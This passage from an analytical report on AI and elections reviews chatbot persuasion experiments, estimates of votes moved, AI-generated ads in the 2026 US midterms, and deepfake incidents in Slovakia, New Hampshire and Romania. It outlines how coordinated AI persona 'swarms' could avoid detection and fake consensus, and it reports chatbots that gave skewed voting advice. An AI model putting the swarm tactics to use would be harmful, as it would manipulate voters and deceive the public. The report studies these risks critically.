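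The main weakness of these studies is their age. Video generators have improved greatly since 2021, and a fake that viewers cannot tell from a real recording might deceive more of them. *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh et al., 2024) found that people spotted fake speeches more accurately with sound and pictures than from a transcript, because they could look and listen for flaws. It also found that generated voices were harder to detect than actors' impressions. Sound and pictures should help people less as these flaws disappear. The comparison with text will probably remain important, though, since many people already believe a false headline that fits what they think of a politician.

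### From a paid conversation to a campaign

Participants in these studies are paid to talk about politics for several minutes, which most voters would not do for free. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that people in their 2025 experiments could stop after two exchanges without losing money but stayed for an average of seven exchanges, or nine minutes. In the 2026 study, the AI's advantage also appeared in 45 of 49 subgroups. These findings show that participants were engaged, but they had already chosen to take a survey. The researchers call voluntary attention the critical bottleneck.

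Participants may also say what they think the researchers want to hear, especially when they know the bot is trying to persuade them, as participants in the election experiments did. The 2026 team's best reply is that some of the effect lasted for months, which is hard to explain as politeness. The election experiments could also understate the danger from a bot that hides its purpose, because people who expect persuasion can be on their guard.

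A change in opinion may also not lead to a change in vote, so converting a shift in points into votes takes further assumptions. Lin and colleagues asked about voting intentions as well as support, but Rand acknowledges that "voting intentions aren't the same as actual votes". The donation experiment measured real behaviour, though with very little at stake. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by several of the same researchers, found sizeable effects on actions such as signing petitions. However, conversations that changed people's opinions more did not reliably make them more likely to act, and the fact-heavy approach that works best on opinions worked less well on actions.

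Participants in these experiments heard from only one side, whereas voters hear from both. The bots for Harris and Trump both worked, each on a different group of people, which suggests that similar bots from two opposing campaigns would partly cancel each other out. Hackenburg and colleagues accept this, but add that influence could then pass to the companies that supply the models, since those companies decide which positions a bot will argue for. They also say that nobody yet knows how often AI persuasion would replace other persuasion and how often it would add to it.

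The effects also fade. After a month, 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained in the British experiments and about a third in the American one. AFP reported about half for the British experiments, which is too high. In the longest follow-up, which the 2026 team carried out in September, 2,782 of its participants rated the same positions again 5 to 10 months after their conversations.

| | Straight after the conversation | 5 to 10 months later |
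|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points, which could be chance |

The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. The team had not planned this follow-up in advance, and nearly a third of participants did not return, although the result held when the researchers adjusted for this dropout.

Because the effect fades, a campaign would probably talk to voters in the last week before the election, or talk to them repeatedly. Hackenburg and colleagues name repeated conversations as a question for future research, because nobody knows whether a second and third conversation would restore the effect, add to it or annoy people. If further conversations add to the effect, the assistants that people already consult every day would have the most influence.

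## Estimates of how many votes AI persuasion could move

To estimate from a persuasion experiment how many votes a campaign could move, an analyst also has to know how many voters the campaign can reach, how many of them pay attention, how many change their vote as well as their opinion, how much of the change lasts until election day, and how much the other side wins back. Each of these lowers the estimate, often by a lot.

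### From opinions to votes

Suppose 5 million people vote in an election, and a campaign's chatbot has a real conversation with 500,000 of them. After subtracting anyone it puts off, it persuades a net 1% to switch from the rival candidate. Those 5,000 switches move the margin by 10,000 votes, or 0.2 percentage points, because each one takes a vote from the rival and gives one to the campaign. Persuading a supporter who would otherwise have stayed at home to vote moves the margin by only one vote.

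In the experiment that Lin, Czarnek and colleagues ran before the 2024 American election, about one person in 25 changed how they said they would vote. The 1% figure assumes that a quarter of this effect remains outside a paid survey. The table changes the other assumptions. To account for fading, it assumes that the conversations take place a month before election day and that 40% of the effect lasts, roughly as in the British experiments.

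| Conversations | Fading | Votes that change sides | Change in the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | None | 5,000 | 10,000 votes, 0.2 points |
| 500,000 | 40% of the effect lasts | 2,000 | 4,000 votes, 0.08 points |
| 100,000 | None | 1,000 | 2,000 votes, 0.04 points |
| 100,000 | 40% of the effect lasts | 400 | 800 votes, 0.016 points |

A rival with its own chatbot would reduce these estimates further. If the rival won back 3,000 of the 5,000 voters in the first row, the margin would move by 4,000 votes instead of 10,000.

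Shifts this small matter only in very close races. In 2000 George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly six million, so even the shift in the last row could have changed that result. But few large elections are that close, and a campaign cannot know in advance which ones will be. A campaign can do more by concentrating its effort. If the 500,000 conversations covered half the voters in each of 20 marginal districts where 50,000 people vote, the margin in each district would move by one percentage point.

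### What ordinary campaigning achieves

Campaigns have tried for decades to change votes with letters, phone calls, advertisements and visits, and political scientists have measured the results in field experiments. In these experiments, a real campaign contacts a randomly chosen group of voters, and researchers compare their votes or stated choices with those of voters it did not contact. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 40 such studies of American elections and added nine of their own. The effects are in percentage points of vote share among the people contacted.

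| Contact | Average effect | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| General election, within two months of election day | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| The same, only visits and phone calls, with the new studies | 0.58 | −0.50 to 1.66 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primary elections | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
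| Ballot measures | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

Kalla and Broockman conclude that the best estimate of campaign contact's effect in general elections is zero. An effect of 0.13 points would mean that a campaign persuades about one in 800 of the voters it contacts. In the example above, contacting 500,000 people would switch 650 votes and move the margin by 0.026 points. The 1% rate assumed in the example is nearly eight times this average. It is outside the range for ordinary contact but within the wider range for visits and calls.

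Rival campaigns cancelling each other out cannot explain the small effects in these experiments, because a rival does not know which voters are in the contacted group and cannot aim its reply at them. Kalla and Broockman think that by the last weeks voters have already heard the information they care about and otherwise decide mostly by party label. This fits the larger effects in ballot measures, where voters have no party label to follow. The figure for primaries also fits but is much less certain.

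Advertising has similarly small effects even when people have to watch it. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) ran weekly survey experiments during the 2016 presidential campaign, testing 49 campaign advertisements on 34,000 people. The control group saw a car insurance advertisement. The political advertisements moved voting intentions by 0.7 points on average, which could be chance, and the effects varied little with the message, the sender or the viewer's party. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) measured real votes in a field experiment with online advertisements and also found only a small effect.

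Repetition does not seem to help much either. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) describes an experiment that showed 1.7 million persuadable American voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months. The ads had a small effect on turnout, far smaller than commentators tend to assume. Another experiment removed political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election and found no detectable effect on turnout or opinions of the candidates.

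Coppock pointed out in *Political ads have little persuasive power* (2020) that small persuasive effects could still decide a close election.

### Whether chatbots would do better

The best reason to expect more from chatbots than from campaigns is Kalla and Broockman's explanation of campaigns' weak effects. If campaigns fail because they repeat what voters already know, a chatbot that can answer a voter's particular question with facts the voter has not heard might succeed. This would also explain why the election chatbots had larger effects in Canada and Poland than in the United States.

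Chatbots could also help campaigns find the few voters who are open to persuasion. Working America, the canvassing organisation that took part in the nine new studies, ran experiments early in the 2016 campaign to find groups of such voters and then concentrated on them. *What Campaigns Need to Know About the Difficulty of Persuading* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) estimates that this gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than ordinary targeting in one state's presidential race. The estimate comes from a weaker design than a randomised experiment, and Kalla and Broockman warn in the longer paper that such results may be flukes. If the gain is real, a chatbot could collect the same information far more cheaply than canvassers by asking thousands of people what worries them.

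On the other hand, canvassers already hold conversations with voters. Working America's canvassers asked each voter which issue mattered most and then argued about that issue, as a good chatbot would. Their randomised experiments in the 2016 general election still found no average effect near election day. In text chat, AI was about twice as persuasive as professional canvassers. Doubling the 0.58-point estimate for personal contact gives a little over 1 point, close to the example's assumption. But the true effect of personal contact might be zero, in which case this calculation would give no effect for AI either.

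Chatbots therefore look most likely to change votes in primaries, referendums and local races, where voters know less and can rely less on party labels. Almost no other method has managed to change votes in the last weeks of an American presidential election.

### The price of a persuaded voter

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compares the cost of persuading voters by chatbot and by advertisement. It starts with two survey experiments with more than 10,000 people. In one, a version of Claude argued to some participants that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower college fees that states charge their own residents, while others watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case. Both raised support by about 13 points immediately and about 5 points five weeks later. In the second experiment,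 a newer version of Claude was no more persuasive than real 30- to 60-second campaign advertisements on three different issues.

They then worked out what it costs to get a voter's attention. For the chatbot, they advertised on Meta's platforms, with and without a $1 payment for taking part, and priced recruitment through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money.

| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
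|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement that viewers cannot skip | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Chatbot, advertised on Meta | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, advertised on Meta with a $1 payment | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, paid participants on Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

The chatbot's lower price depends on using different assumptions for the chatbot and the advertisements. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of an advertisement's effect in a survey remains in real life. The median answer was 14%, but they used the lowest, 1%, because campaign effects are usually tiny and experts tend to overestimate them. For the chatbot, they assumed that the whole survey effect remains in real life. They also used the higher of two prices for the advertisements.

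Applying the median expert's 14% to the advertisements alone would cut their cost to about $7 per persuaded voter, far below the chatbot's. Applying it to both would raise the chatbot's cost to between $340 and $530. An equal discount may understate the chatbot's effect, since someone who chooses to talk to a chatbot is probably paying more attention than someone waiting for a video to start. But if advertisements keep 1% of their effect, the chatbot would need to keep between half and three quarters of its effect to be cheaper. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the unequal treatment and note that people on Prolific engaged more with the chatbot than those from Meta.

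A "persuaded voter" here is someone who supports a policy five weeks later. That person may still vote as before, so changing an actual vote must cost more with both methods.

AI persuasion is also limited by how few people choose to talk to a chatbot. Of 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement offering payment, 73, or about 0.9%, said at least two things to the chatbot. At that rate, a campaign that advertised to the 500,000 voters in the earlier example would get about 4,400 conversations, and a net 1% of those is 44 votes. Chen and colleagues calculated that showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults might win 57,000 votes, while a month of YouTube advertisements reaching 42 million people might win 21,000. The two methods would win almost the same number of votes per person who sees an advertisement, because the chatbot's much larger effect on each person it talks to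 makes up for the small number of conversations.

Chen and colleagues concluded that chatbots did not yet pose a substantially greater threat than existing methods. They used models from late 2024 and early 2025 and instructed the chatbot to build rapport and show compassion, which is similar to approaches that were less effective in later experiments than presenting many facts. A chatbot twice as persuasive would halve the cost per persuaded voter, but it would not get more people to start a conversation.

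A company whose assistant people already use does not have to pay for their attention, and Chen and colleagues estimate that the computing for a conversation costs about five cents. With a 5-point effect, that is $1 per persuaded voter. Even if only 1% of the effect remained, the cost would be $100, the same as their figure for advertisements.

### Artificial crowds

These calculations treat each voter separately, but people also care what others think. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; later published in *Science*) argues that AI could fake public agreement. In the paper, a "swarm" is a set of AI-controlled accounts that keep their identities and memories over time, pursue a shared goal in different voices and adapt to people's reactions. The accounts can work across several platforms with little human supervision.

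In this argument, one operator could control thousands of these personas. Because each writes in its own style and posts at its own times, detection systems that look for accounts behaving alike would miss them. The personas would join many separate communities, introduce the same idea in each and "like" one another's posts. Members would then see agreement among people who appear to have reached the same view independently. Schroeder and colleagues claim that people adjust their opinions to their peers more than to evidence, so some members would adopt the idea and repeat it, making the apparent majority partly real.

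Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as conditional, and more likely where platforms reward coordinated activity. They accept that their main precedent is weak. In 2016 Russia's Internet Research Agency ran a large covert operation on Twitter, but 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute this partly to the cost and slow pace of human operators, which AI would remove, and add that Russia also wanted to spread distrust. But the figures suggest that a narrow audience limited the operation more than a shortage of posts did. AI would solve that problem only if its personas could win followers, and this part of the argument most needs evidence.

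The claim about peers also needs qualifying, because research cited by Simon and Altay shows that people tend to trust their own beliefs over what others tell them. In laboratory studies, repeating a claim makes it more believable, but the effect disappears when people distrust the source. When researchers repeated false statements by Trump, Republicans believed them more and Democrats less. A swarm would therefore have to earn a community's trust first. Personas that spent months as ordinary, helpful members might do so, unlike crude automated accounts.

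An artificial crowd is also more plausible in a local race or a party primary than across a whole country. A hundred personas would go unnoticed among a million users, but they would make up a fifth of the posters if they joined a town discussion group with 400 regulars.

Schroeder and colleagues also expect swarms to run millions of small experiments and spread whatever works. A swarm can easily count likes and replies but cannot see how anyone votes. Chen and colleagues note that how persuasive people find a message is rarely related to how much it changes their opinions, so a swarm that learned from approving replies might become popular without becoming persuasive.

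Some of the harms they describe do not depend on changing votes, so they are not included in estimates of switched votes. Thousands of personas could harass a journalist or candidate until the target withdrew from public life, or spread doubts about an electoral commission until people accepted a postponed election.

### Whether attention is the real limit

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argue that making misinformation cheaper to produce changes little. More would spread only if people wanted more than they can already find. False stories are already plentiful and free, yet the average internet user reads very few of them. A small, very active group consumes most of them, and its members tend to be strong partisans or to distrust institutions. AI does not give people more time to read, so most new material would go unseen.

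They make a similar argument about quality. AI can improve reliable news as well as false stories, and people read far more reliable news. To shift the balance toward misleading content, AI would have to increase that content's appeal 20 to 100 times as much as it increased the appeal of reliable content.

This argument is strong against the fear that floods of fake articles will swing a national election. The Russian operation of 2016 fits it well, as does the difficulty Chen and colleagues had finding people willing to chat. The argument is weaker against persuasion that doesn't rely on misinformation. A chatbot can change opinions with mostly accurate facts, so the small amount of false news that people read is weak evidence of how much a chatbot could persuade them.

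It also leaves out much of what worries Schroeder and colleagues. People do not seek out a fake majority, but they may come across one in a group they joined to talk about schools or football. Total attention is fixed, but AI personas can still take a larger share of it from human members. In 2023, Simon, Altay and Mercier mentioned chatbots that build relationships with people and then feed them misinformation, but set the idea aside as entirely speculative.

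Demand also works differently for assistants. Someone who asks a chatbot how to register to vote, or what a candidate thinks about pensions, wants help but will also read any propaganda in the answer. In March 2025 the leading chatbots already had an estimated 121 million daily users, according to Chen and colleagues.

Most of the evidence about attention comes from wealthy democracies with many competing news sources. Simon, Altay and Mercier say they cannot rule out larger effects elsewhere, where there is less data and voters may have fewer reliable outlets.

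## AI content counted in real elections

Counts from 2024 found that little AI content had reached voters. In the American midterm elections of November 2026, campaigns and outside groups spent more than $187 million showing voters ads that used AI, but two of the best-known targets of these ads won their races.

### Low counts in 2024

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported in December 2024 that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers had found during that year's major elections, including those in the United States, India, Britain and the European Union. Meta had an interest in reporting a low figure. The fact-checkers are outside organisations that choose which posts to rate, so the figure also leaves out anything they missed or didn't examine.

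In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University instead studied individual cases, which the magazine WIRED had collected from elections around the world. In half of them, nobody meant to deceive. One American candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis, for example, used a clone of it to read out what he typed. For the deceptive half, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that making similar content without AI, by hiring a voice actor or a photo editor, would have cost a modest amount.

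Their conclusion that political misinformation is not mainly an AI problem is well supported for 2024. But the list came from cases journalists had noticed, so it is better evidence of what the fakes were like than of how many there were. The cost comparison also considers one fake at a time, whereas a campaign may want hundreds of versions.

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, found 16 viral AI fakes during the British general election of 2024 and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined. A later report on the American presidential election found no evidence that AI content had changed the result, though it had too little data to be sure.

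### Counting every image in a Canadian campaign

A list of known fakes cannot show what share of political content is fake, because it leaves out everything genuine. To avoid this problem in *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025) collected 187,778 posts about the April federal election from X, Bluesky and Reddit and ran a detection program on the images.

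The program classed 5.86% of the images as deepfakes. The share was 8.66% for right-leaning accounts and 4.42% for left-leaning ones. Most of the fakes were harmless or had nothing to do with politics, and the harmful ones drew only 0.12% of all views on X.

The figure for views is probably more reliable than the figure for images. If the program wrongly flagged one in fifty genuine images, about a third of the images it counted as deepfakes would be genuine. But that error would hardly change the conclusion that harmful fakes had a tiny audience. The team also found that realistic fabricated images, though less common, attracted more engagement than other fakes, which matters more as image generators improve.

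### The rise in the 2026 midterms

On 28 May 2026, political scientists published the first figures from the most detailed count of AI in campaign advertising, in the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026). Project staff find the ads by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers, and watching for AI images as they record the content of political ads. They take the cost of showing each ad from AdImpact, a company that estimates advertising spending. The count covers broadcast television, streaming services on television sets, and online advertising.

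The project updated the count in September in *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026). NDTV's *AI-Generated Political Ads Flood US Midterms, Raising Deepfake Concerns* (2026) and IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026) reported October's figures. KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* and CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reported the final figures, from the last weekend before the 3 November vote.

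| Date of the count | AI ads found | Spending on showing them | Republican sponsors | Ads with an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% of ads | 48% |
| Early September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 80% of ads, 83% of spending | 31% |
| 11 October | 220 | Over $137 million | 81% of ads, 88% of spending | 27% |
| Last weekend before the vote | Close to 300 | Over $187 million | Over 90% of spending | Fewer than half |

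Democratic sponsors accounted for 18% of the ads in May and 12% in October. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) puts the Republican share of the ads in the final count at 90%. That figure is probably the share of spending, since Republican sponsors had paid for only 81% of the ads three weeks earlier.

Campaigns used more AI as the year went on. Twenty of the 33 ads in the May count had first appeared since the beginning of April. But the project also searched more thoroughly over time. In May its own staff had only just begun to check ads for AI images, so the count relied mainly on disclaimers and news stories. By September they were finding ads that had no disclaimer and no press coverage. This could explain part of the fall in the share of ads with a disclaimer, which might otherwise suggest that campaigns were becoming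 less honest.

The project found less than $50,000 of spending on AI ads in the whole 2024 election cycle, which makes the increase more than 3,000-fold. The exact multiple means little, because the project described its tracking of AI as a new line of analysis in May 2026 and may have examined the 2024 ads less closely. But spending certainly rose from almost nothing to a nine-figure sum.

The $187 million spent on AI ads in all races over the whole cycle was a small part of campaign spending. Wesleyan Media Project (2026) reported that the two parties' supporters spent $463 million, about two and a half times as much, on Senate ads alone in the two weeks to 11 October.

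### What the count misses and what it includes

The project calls its total an undercount. No federal law requires campaigns to disclose their use of AI, and *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (Franz and Ridout, 2026) attributes the missing disclaimers to a patchwork of state laws. Staff can spot an obvious deepfake, but they will miss subtler uses, such as a generated sunset behind a real candidate.

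The count also leaves out unpaid content, such as a meme that a supporter posts or a video on a candidate's own account. It doesn't cover conversations with AI either, though these have changed opinions more than any other form of AI content in experiments. In April a Republican operative told Axios that AI agents that phone voters to persuade them were on the horizon (*GOP campaigns go all-in on AI*, 2026).

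As a measure of deception, however, the total is too high, because it includes every ad in which the project found AI, whatever the AI was used for. Travis Ridout, one of the project's directors, mentioned AI-generated handshakes that replaced stock footage, according to UA.News' *US campaigns spent over $137 million on AI ads* (2026). Erika Franklin Fowler, another director, distinguished between satire that pokes fun at a candidate and lifelike deepfakes, in WSHU's *A Connecticut report shows uptick in AI campaign ads nationally* (2026). The published totals do not separate these uses, so nobody can tell from them how much of the $187 million was spent on ads that could fool a viewer.

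Ad spending is also a poor measure of how many people saw an ad. A political action committee called Front Line Action spent about $92,000 on advertising against Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan. News organisations around the world then described its AI ad at no cost to the committee.

### The ads against Talarico and El-Sayed

In March the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee released an AI-generated video of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas. He appears to read out posts he wrote years earlier, including one about radicalised white men as a terrorist threat, and to add remarks agreeing with them. Talarico did write the posts, but he never filmed the video or made the added remarks. The label "AI generated" was small and easy to miss, according to The Straits Times' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns*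 (2026). The committee replied that Democrats were panicking at Talarico's own words.

His Republican opponent, Ken Paxton, went further and showed Talarico scribbling in a Bible with a crayon while giving an invented speech about God and gender. A label appeared for three seconds, according to UA.News' *More than $187 million spent on AI political ads in the US*.

A conservative group, Citizens for Sanity, published six more AI ads about Talarico. *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026) compared them with what he had said. In one, he rolls out a mat that welcomes everybody at the border while armed men cheer. Talarico had once said that the border should have a welcome mat and also a lock on the door. Critics were leaving out the lock before anyone made the AI ad, so the falsehood did not originate with AI. The ads were shown about 1.4 million times on Facebook, including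 repeat showings to the same person.

Front Line Action's ad showed El-Sayed, who is Muslim, laughing over a board game with cards that read "Celebrate 9/11" and "Death to America". It also contained a fabricated family photograph of him with four women in full veils. Unlike most AI ads, it carried a disclaimer. A satirical ad from his opponent, Mike Rogers, showed El-Sayed and other left-wing politicians in ancient Greek armour, plotting inside a Trojan horse to take over Michigan.

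Republicans attacked one another in the same way. In the Texas primary, an ad for Paxton showed Senator John Cornyn dancing with a Democratic congresswoman, and Cornyn's campaign answered with an AI-generated Paxton driving around with two mistresses.

### Why the results do not settle whether the ads worked

El-Sayed beat Rogers and Talarico beat Paxton, in a year when Democrats won heavily across the country. The AI ads could still have moved votes without changing who won. About 8 million people vote in a midterm in Talarico's state, so if the ads about him had cut his winning margin from five points to four, they would have reduced it by about 80,000 votes.

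The party split makes the results even less informative. Republican sponsors accounted for over 90% of spending on AI ads, so a bad year for Republicans put most of those ads on the losing side whether or not they helped. Crediting AI with Paxton's primary victory over Cornyn would be as unfounded as concluding from those losses that the ads failed. Polls that predicted the Democratic victory don't help isolate the ads' effect, because respondents had already been seeing the ads for months.

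Political experts have given confident but conflicting opinions on whether the deepfake ads worked. In March, The Straits Times reported that strategists and experts thought the ads appeared to be effective. In November, the strategists who spoke to KPBS thought the ads had not moved voters. Neither group had a comparison between voters who saw the ads and similar voters who did not. The older field experiments suggest that ordinary campaign contact changes very few votes close to a general election, and an effect that small could not be detected in the results of any single race.

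### Explanations after the vote

Basil Smikle, a Democratic strategist, thought the ads often became too absurd to persuade, and that effective ads have real people telling true stories. Voters may have found the ads manipulative because many altered real pictures or showed unbelievable scenes, according to *New York Times* reporting cited by CNA. A programmer in Dallas told KPBS that he remembered seeing AI ads but none of the details, and that he took the use of AI as a sign that the campaign didn't care about its work. Talarico tried to appeal to voters who disliked AI ads by ending his own ads with the line "Made by humans, not A.I."

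Surveys suggest that voters dislike the practice. In one by the AAPC Foundation, a nonprofit group, 73% of respondents called it unacceptable for a campaign to create images or videos with AI, and 95% objected to a video in which an opponent says something he never said, according to UA.News' *US identifies 220 political ads created partly with AI* (2026). But voters have long complained about negative advertising, and campaigns have kept using it. Ridout warned that people may recognise a video as artificial and still absorb the false claim in it.

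Other experts said that voters' discontent had worked against the Republican ads. If so, no style of advertising would have saved the party, and the AI ads may have done about as well as ordinary ones.

New York University's Center on Tech Policy offered a different account in October, before the vote. It suggested that AI ads are likely to be more useful for mobilising voters and raising money than for changing anyone's choice of candidate. That would explain why some of the ads are absurd. An ad showing a Trojan horse full of communists will not win over a Democrat, but it may amuse a Republican enough to donate or vote. The account also fits the field experiments, which found weak persuasion. Wesleyan's data on ad spending cannot test it, because they don't show who donated or voted.

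Republicans probably used AI more because they were more comfortable with it. Ridout points to their more favourable attitude to the technology, and the Trump administration had spent a year publishing its own AI videos. Democratic operatives worried about privacy and their own jobs, according to Axios. In 2024 both parties had mostly held back. A November 2025 study by the Center for Democracy & Technology found that campaigns had feared a bad reaction from the press and the public.

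AI ads are cheaper to make, so campaigns have a reason to keep using them even if they persuade no better than other ads. Fred Davis, who makes campaign ads, said that a scene that once cost $2 million to film now costs about $200,000 to generate. Ridout expects the lower cost to help candidates with little money. The Republican committee of Loudoun County, Virginia, for instance, made three AI ads against the state's governor in February. Ads from local groups like this barely affect a count based on spending.

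Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist, predicts that by 2028 viewers will be unable to tell AI ads from filmed ones, and that campaigns will show individuals different versions based on their online behaviour. More realistic AI ads seem very likely. The benefit of targeting is more doubtful, because tailoring messages to individuals added little in the large persuasion experiments, although choosing who sees an ad is different from tailoring its message.

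Saifuddin Ahmed, who studies deepfakes at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, told CNA that fakes let people dismiss real evidence as invented, and that the gradual loss of trust in institutions is a bigger threat than changed votes. In a University of California, San Diego survey, about 61% of Americans and 66% of Republicans were concerned that misleading deepfakes had affected the midterms. This concern doesn't necessarily mean they had lost trust, and it may come partly from heavy press coverage of the ads.

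CNA also reported that foreign covert campaigns, many of them run with AI, struggled to find an American audience.

### What voters asked chatbots

Counts of ads leave out voters who ask chatbots about an election. The Pew Research Center found in October 2026 that only 8% of American adults had used a chatbot for information about that year's election (cited in Bode and Groome, 2026, *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*). That is still more than 20 million people. The number who got election information from AI may be higher, because some people probably also read AI answers at the top of search results without thinking of them as a chatbot.

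Jonathan Nagler of New York University studied two collections of conversations, one with ChatGPT and one with Grok, and found that between 5 and 18% of the requests were political. People asked mostly for facts, such as the date of an election, and much less often for judgments, such as whom to vote for. The ChatGPT conversations came from people who had agreed to share them, and Grok is built into the social network X, where users often talk about politics. Neither group is typical, so the range is a poor estimate for the public as a whole.

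Kevin Greene of Princeton tested how well AI systems answer questions about voter eligibility and when, where and how to vote. Accuracy was mostly between 92 and 95%, though some models refused to answer. Answers were consistently less accurate in Spanish than in English or Chinese.

This looks much better than the results of an earlier test. In February 2024, election officials and other experts rated answers from five leading models for the AI Democracy Projects and judged about half of the answers inaccurate. The tests used different questions and grading standards, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain, but it was probably large.

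If 5 million Americans had each asked a chatbot one question about how to vote, an error rate of 5 to 8% would have given 250,000 to 400,000 of them a wrong answer. Some of those might have missed a deadline or gone to the wrong place. These are mistakes rather than manipulation, and most would not favour either party. The weaker answers in Spanish are an exception because they put Spanish-speaking voters at a disadvantage.

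Mark Krass of the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, tested six chatbots with requests involving conspiracy theories, deepfakes and deceptive images, such as a picture of a dumpster full of ballots. The chatbots were good at rejecting the conspiracy theories. One of the six was ChatGPT running GPT-4o, which OpenAI had replaced long before the midterms, so voters in November were mostly using other models.

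Answers to questions that call for judgment are harder to grade. Before the Dutch parliamentary election of October 2025, the Netherlands' data protection authority tested voting advice by giving four chatbots profiles of invented voters, each closely matching one party's positions. In about 56% of cases, the chatbot ranked either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first, regardless of which party the profile matched. The authority did not claim that anyone had designed the chatbots to do this, but a voter whose views were closest to a smaller centrist party would often have been recommended the wrong party.

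## Covert influence operations and election incidents that used AI

Influence operations hide their sponsors, so counts of advertising spending miss them. The public learns about them from a few famous incidents and from the companies and researchers who catch them. Operators now routinely use AI to write, translate and fake content, but most operations still reach few real people, and nobody has shown that AI content decided an election.

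### Slovakia, New Hampshire and Romania

Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election of 30 September 2023, an audio recording spread online in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the vote with a journalist. Both said the conversation never happened, and fact-checkers found signs that it was made with AI. The recording was hard to rebut because Slovak media and politicians are supposed to stay silent about the campaign during the 48 hours before a vote. Meta's rules on manipulated media at the time covered only video.

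Progressive Slovakia lost to Robert Fico's party, Smer, by 18% to 23%, and some commentators called it the first election swung by a deepfake. They often cited exit polls that had put Progressive Slovakia ahead. But exit pollsters question people who have already voted, so the exit polls should have reflected any votes the deepfake changed. The gap between the exit polls and the result is better evidence of bad polling than of a late swing. Smer had also led most opinion polls that year.

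Smer beat Progressive Slovakia by nearly 150,000 votes. To have decided the election, the recording would have had to move about 75,000 people, or one voter in 40, from Progressive Slovakia to Smer. Nobody measured how many voters heard it or believed it. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, argue that the focus on one recording obscures older problems, such as low trust in institutions and Slovak politicians who spread pro-Russian falsehoods themselves.

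On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, between 5,000 and 25,000 people received a phone call in which an AI clone of Joe Biden's voice urged Democrats to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for a rival candidate, had paid a magician $150 to make the recording. The magician said it took him less than 20 minutes. Kramer claimed he wanted to warn people about AI.

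The calls cannot have changed the winner. Biden was not on the ballot, but he won on write-in votes by a margin of more than 50,000. He would have won even if all 25,000 people called had meant to vote for him and had stayed at home. The calls might have mattered in a close race.

Soon afterwards, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that the law on robocalls covers AI voices. It also fined Kramer $6 million, and the phone company that carried the calls settled for $1 million. In June 2025, however, a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate. His lawyers had argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national party had not approved its date.

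Romania is the only one of the three countries where a court overturned the result. Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent whom most polls had put in single figures, won the first round of the presidential election on 24 November 2024 with about 23%. Two weeks later the Constitutional Court annulled the vote. Its reasons included the "non-transparent" use of digital technologies and artificial intelligence, which is why the case appears on lists of AI incidents.

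The intelligence documents that the president declassified before the ruling mainly described a surge in TikTok activity and paid promotion. About 25,000 TikTok accounts had become very active in the two weeks before the vote, and one TikTok user had paid about $381,000 to people who promoted Georgescu. Influencers also took money to describe an ideal president without naming him, and commenters supplied the name. All of this was possible without AI. Someone may have used AI to write comments or run accounts, but the published documents contained little evidence of this.

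It is also partly unclear who paid for the campaign. Romanian journalists reported that the National Liberal Party, then in government, had funded part of the influencer campaign, apparently without meaning to help Georgescu. The Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, said in January 2025 that courts should not annul elections on the basis of classified intelligence alone. Nobody has established how many votes the TikTok campaign won or how many of those were due to AI.

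### A propaganda site before and after AI

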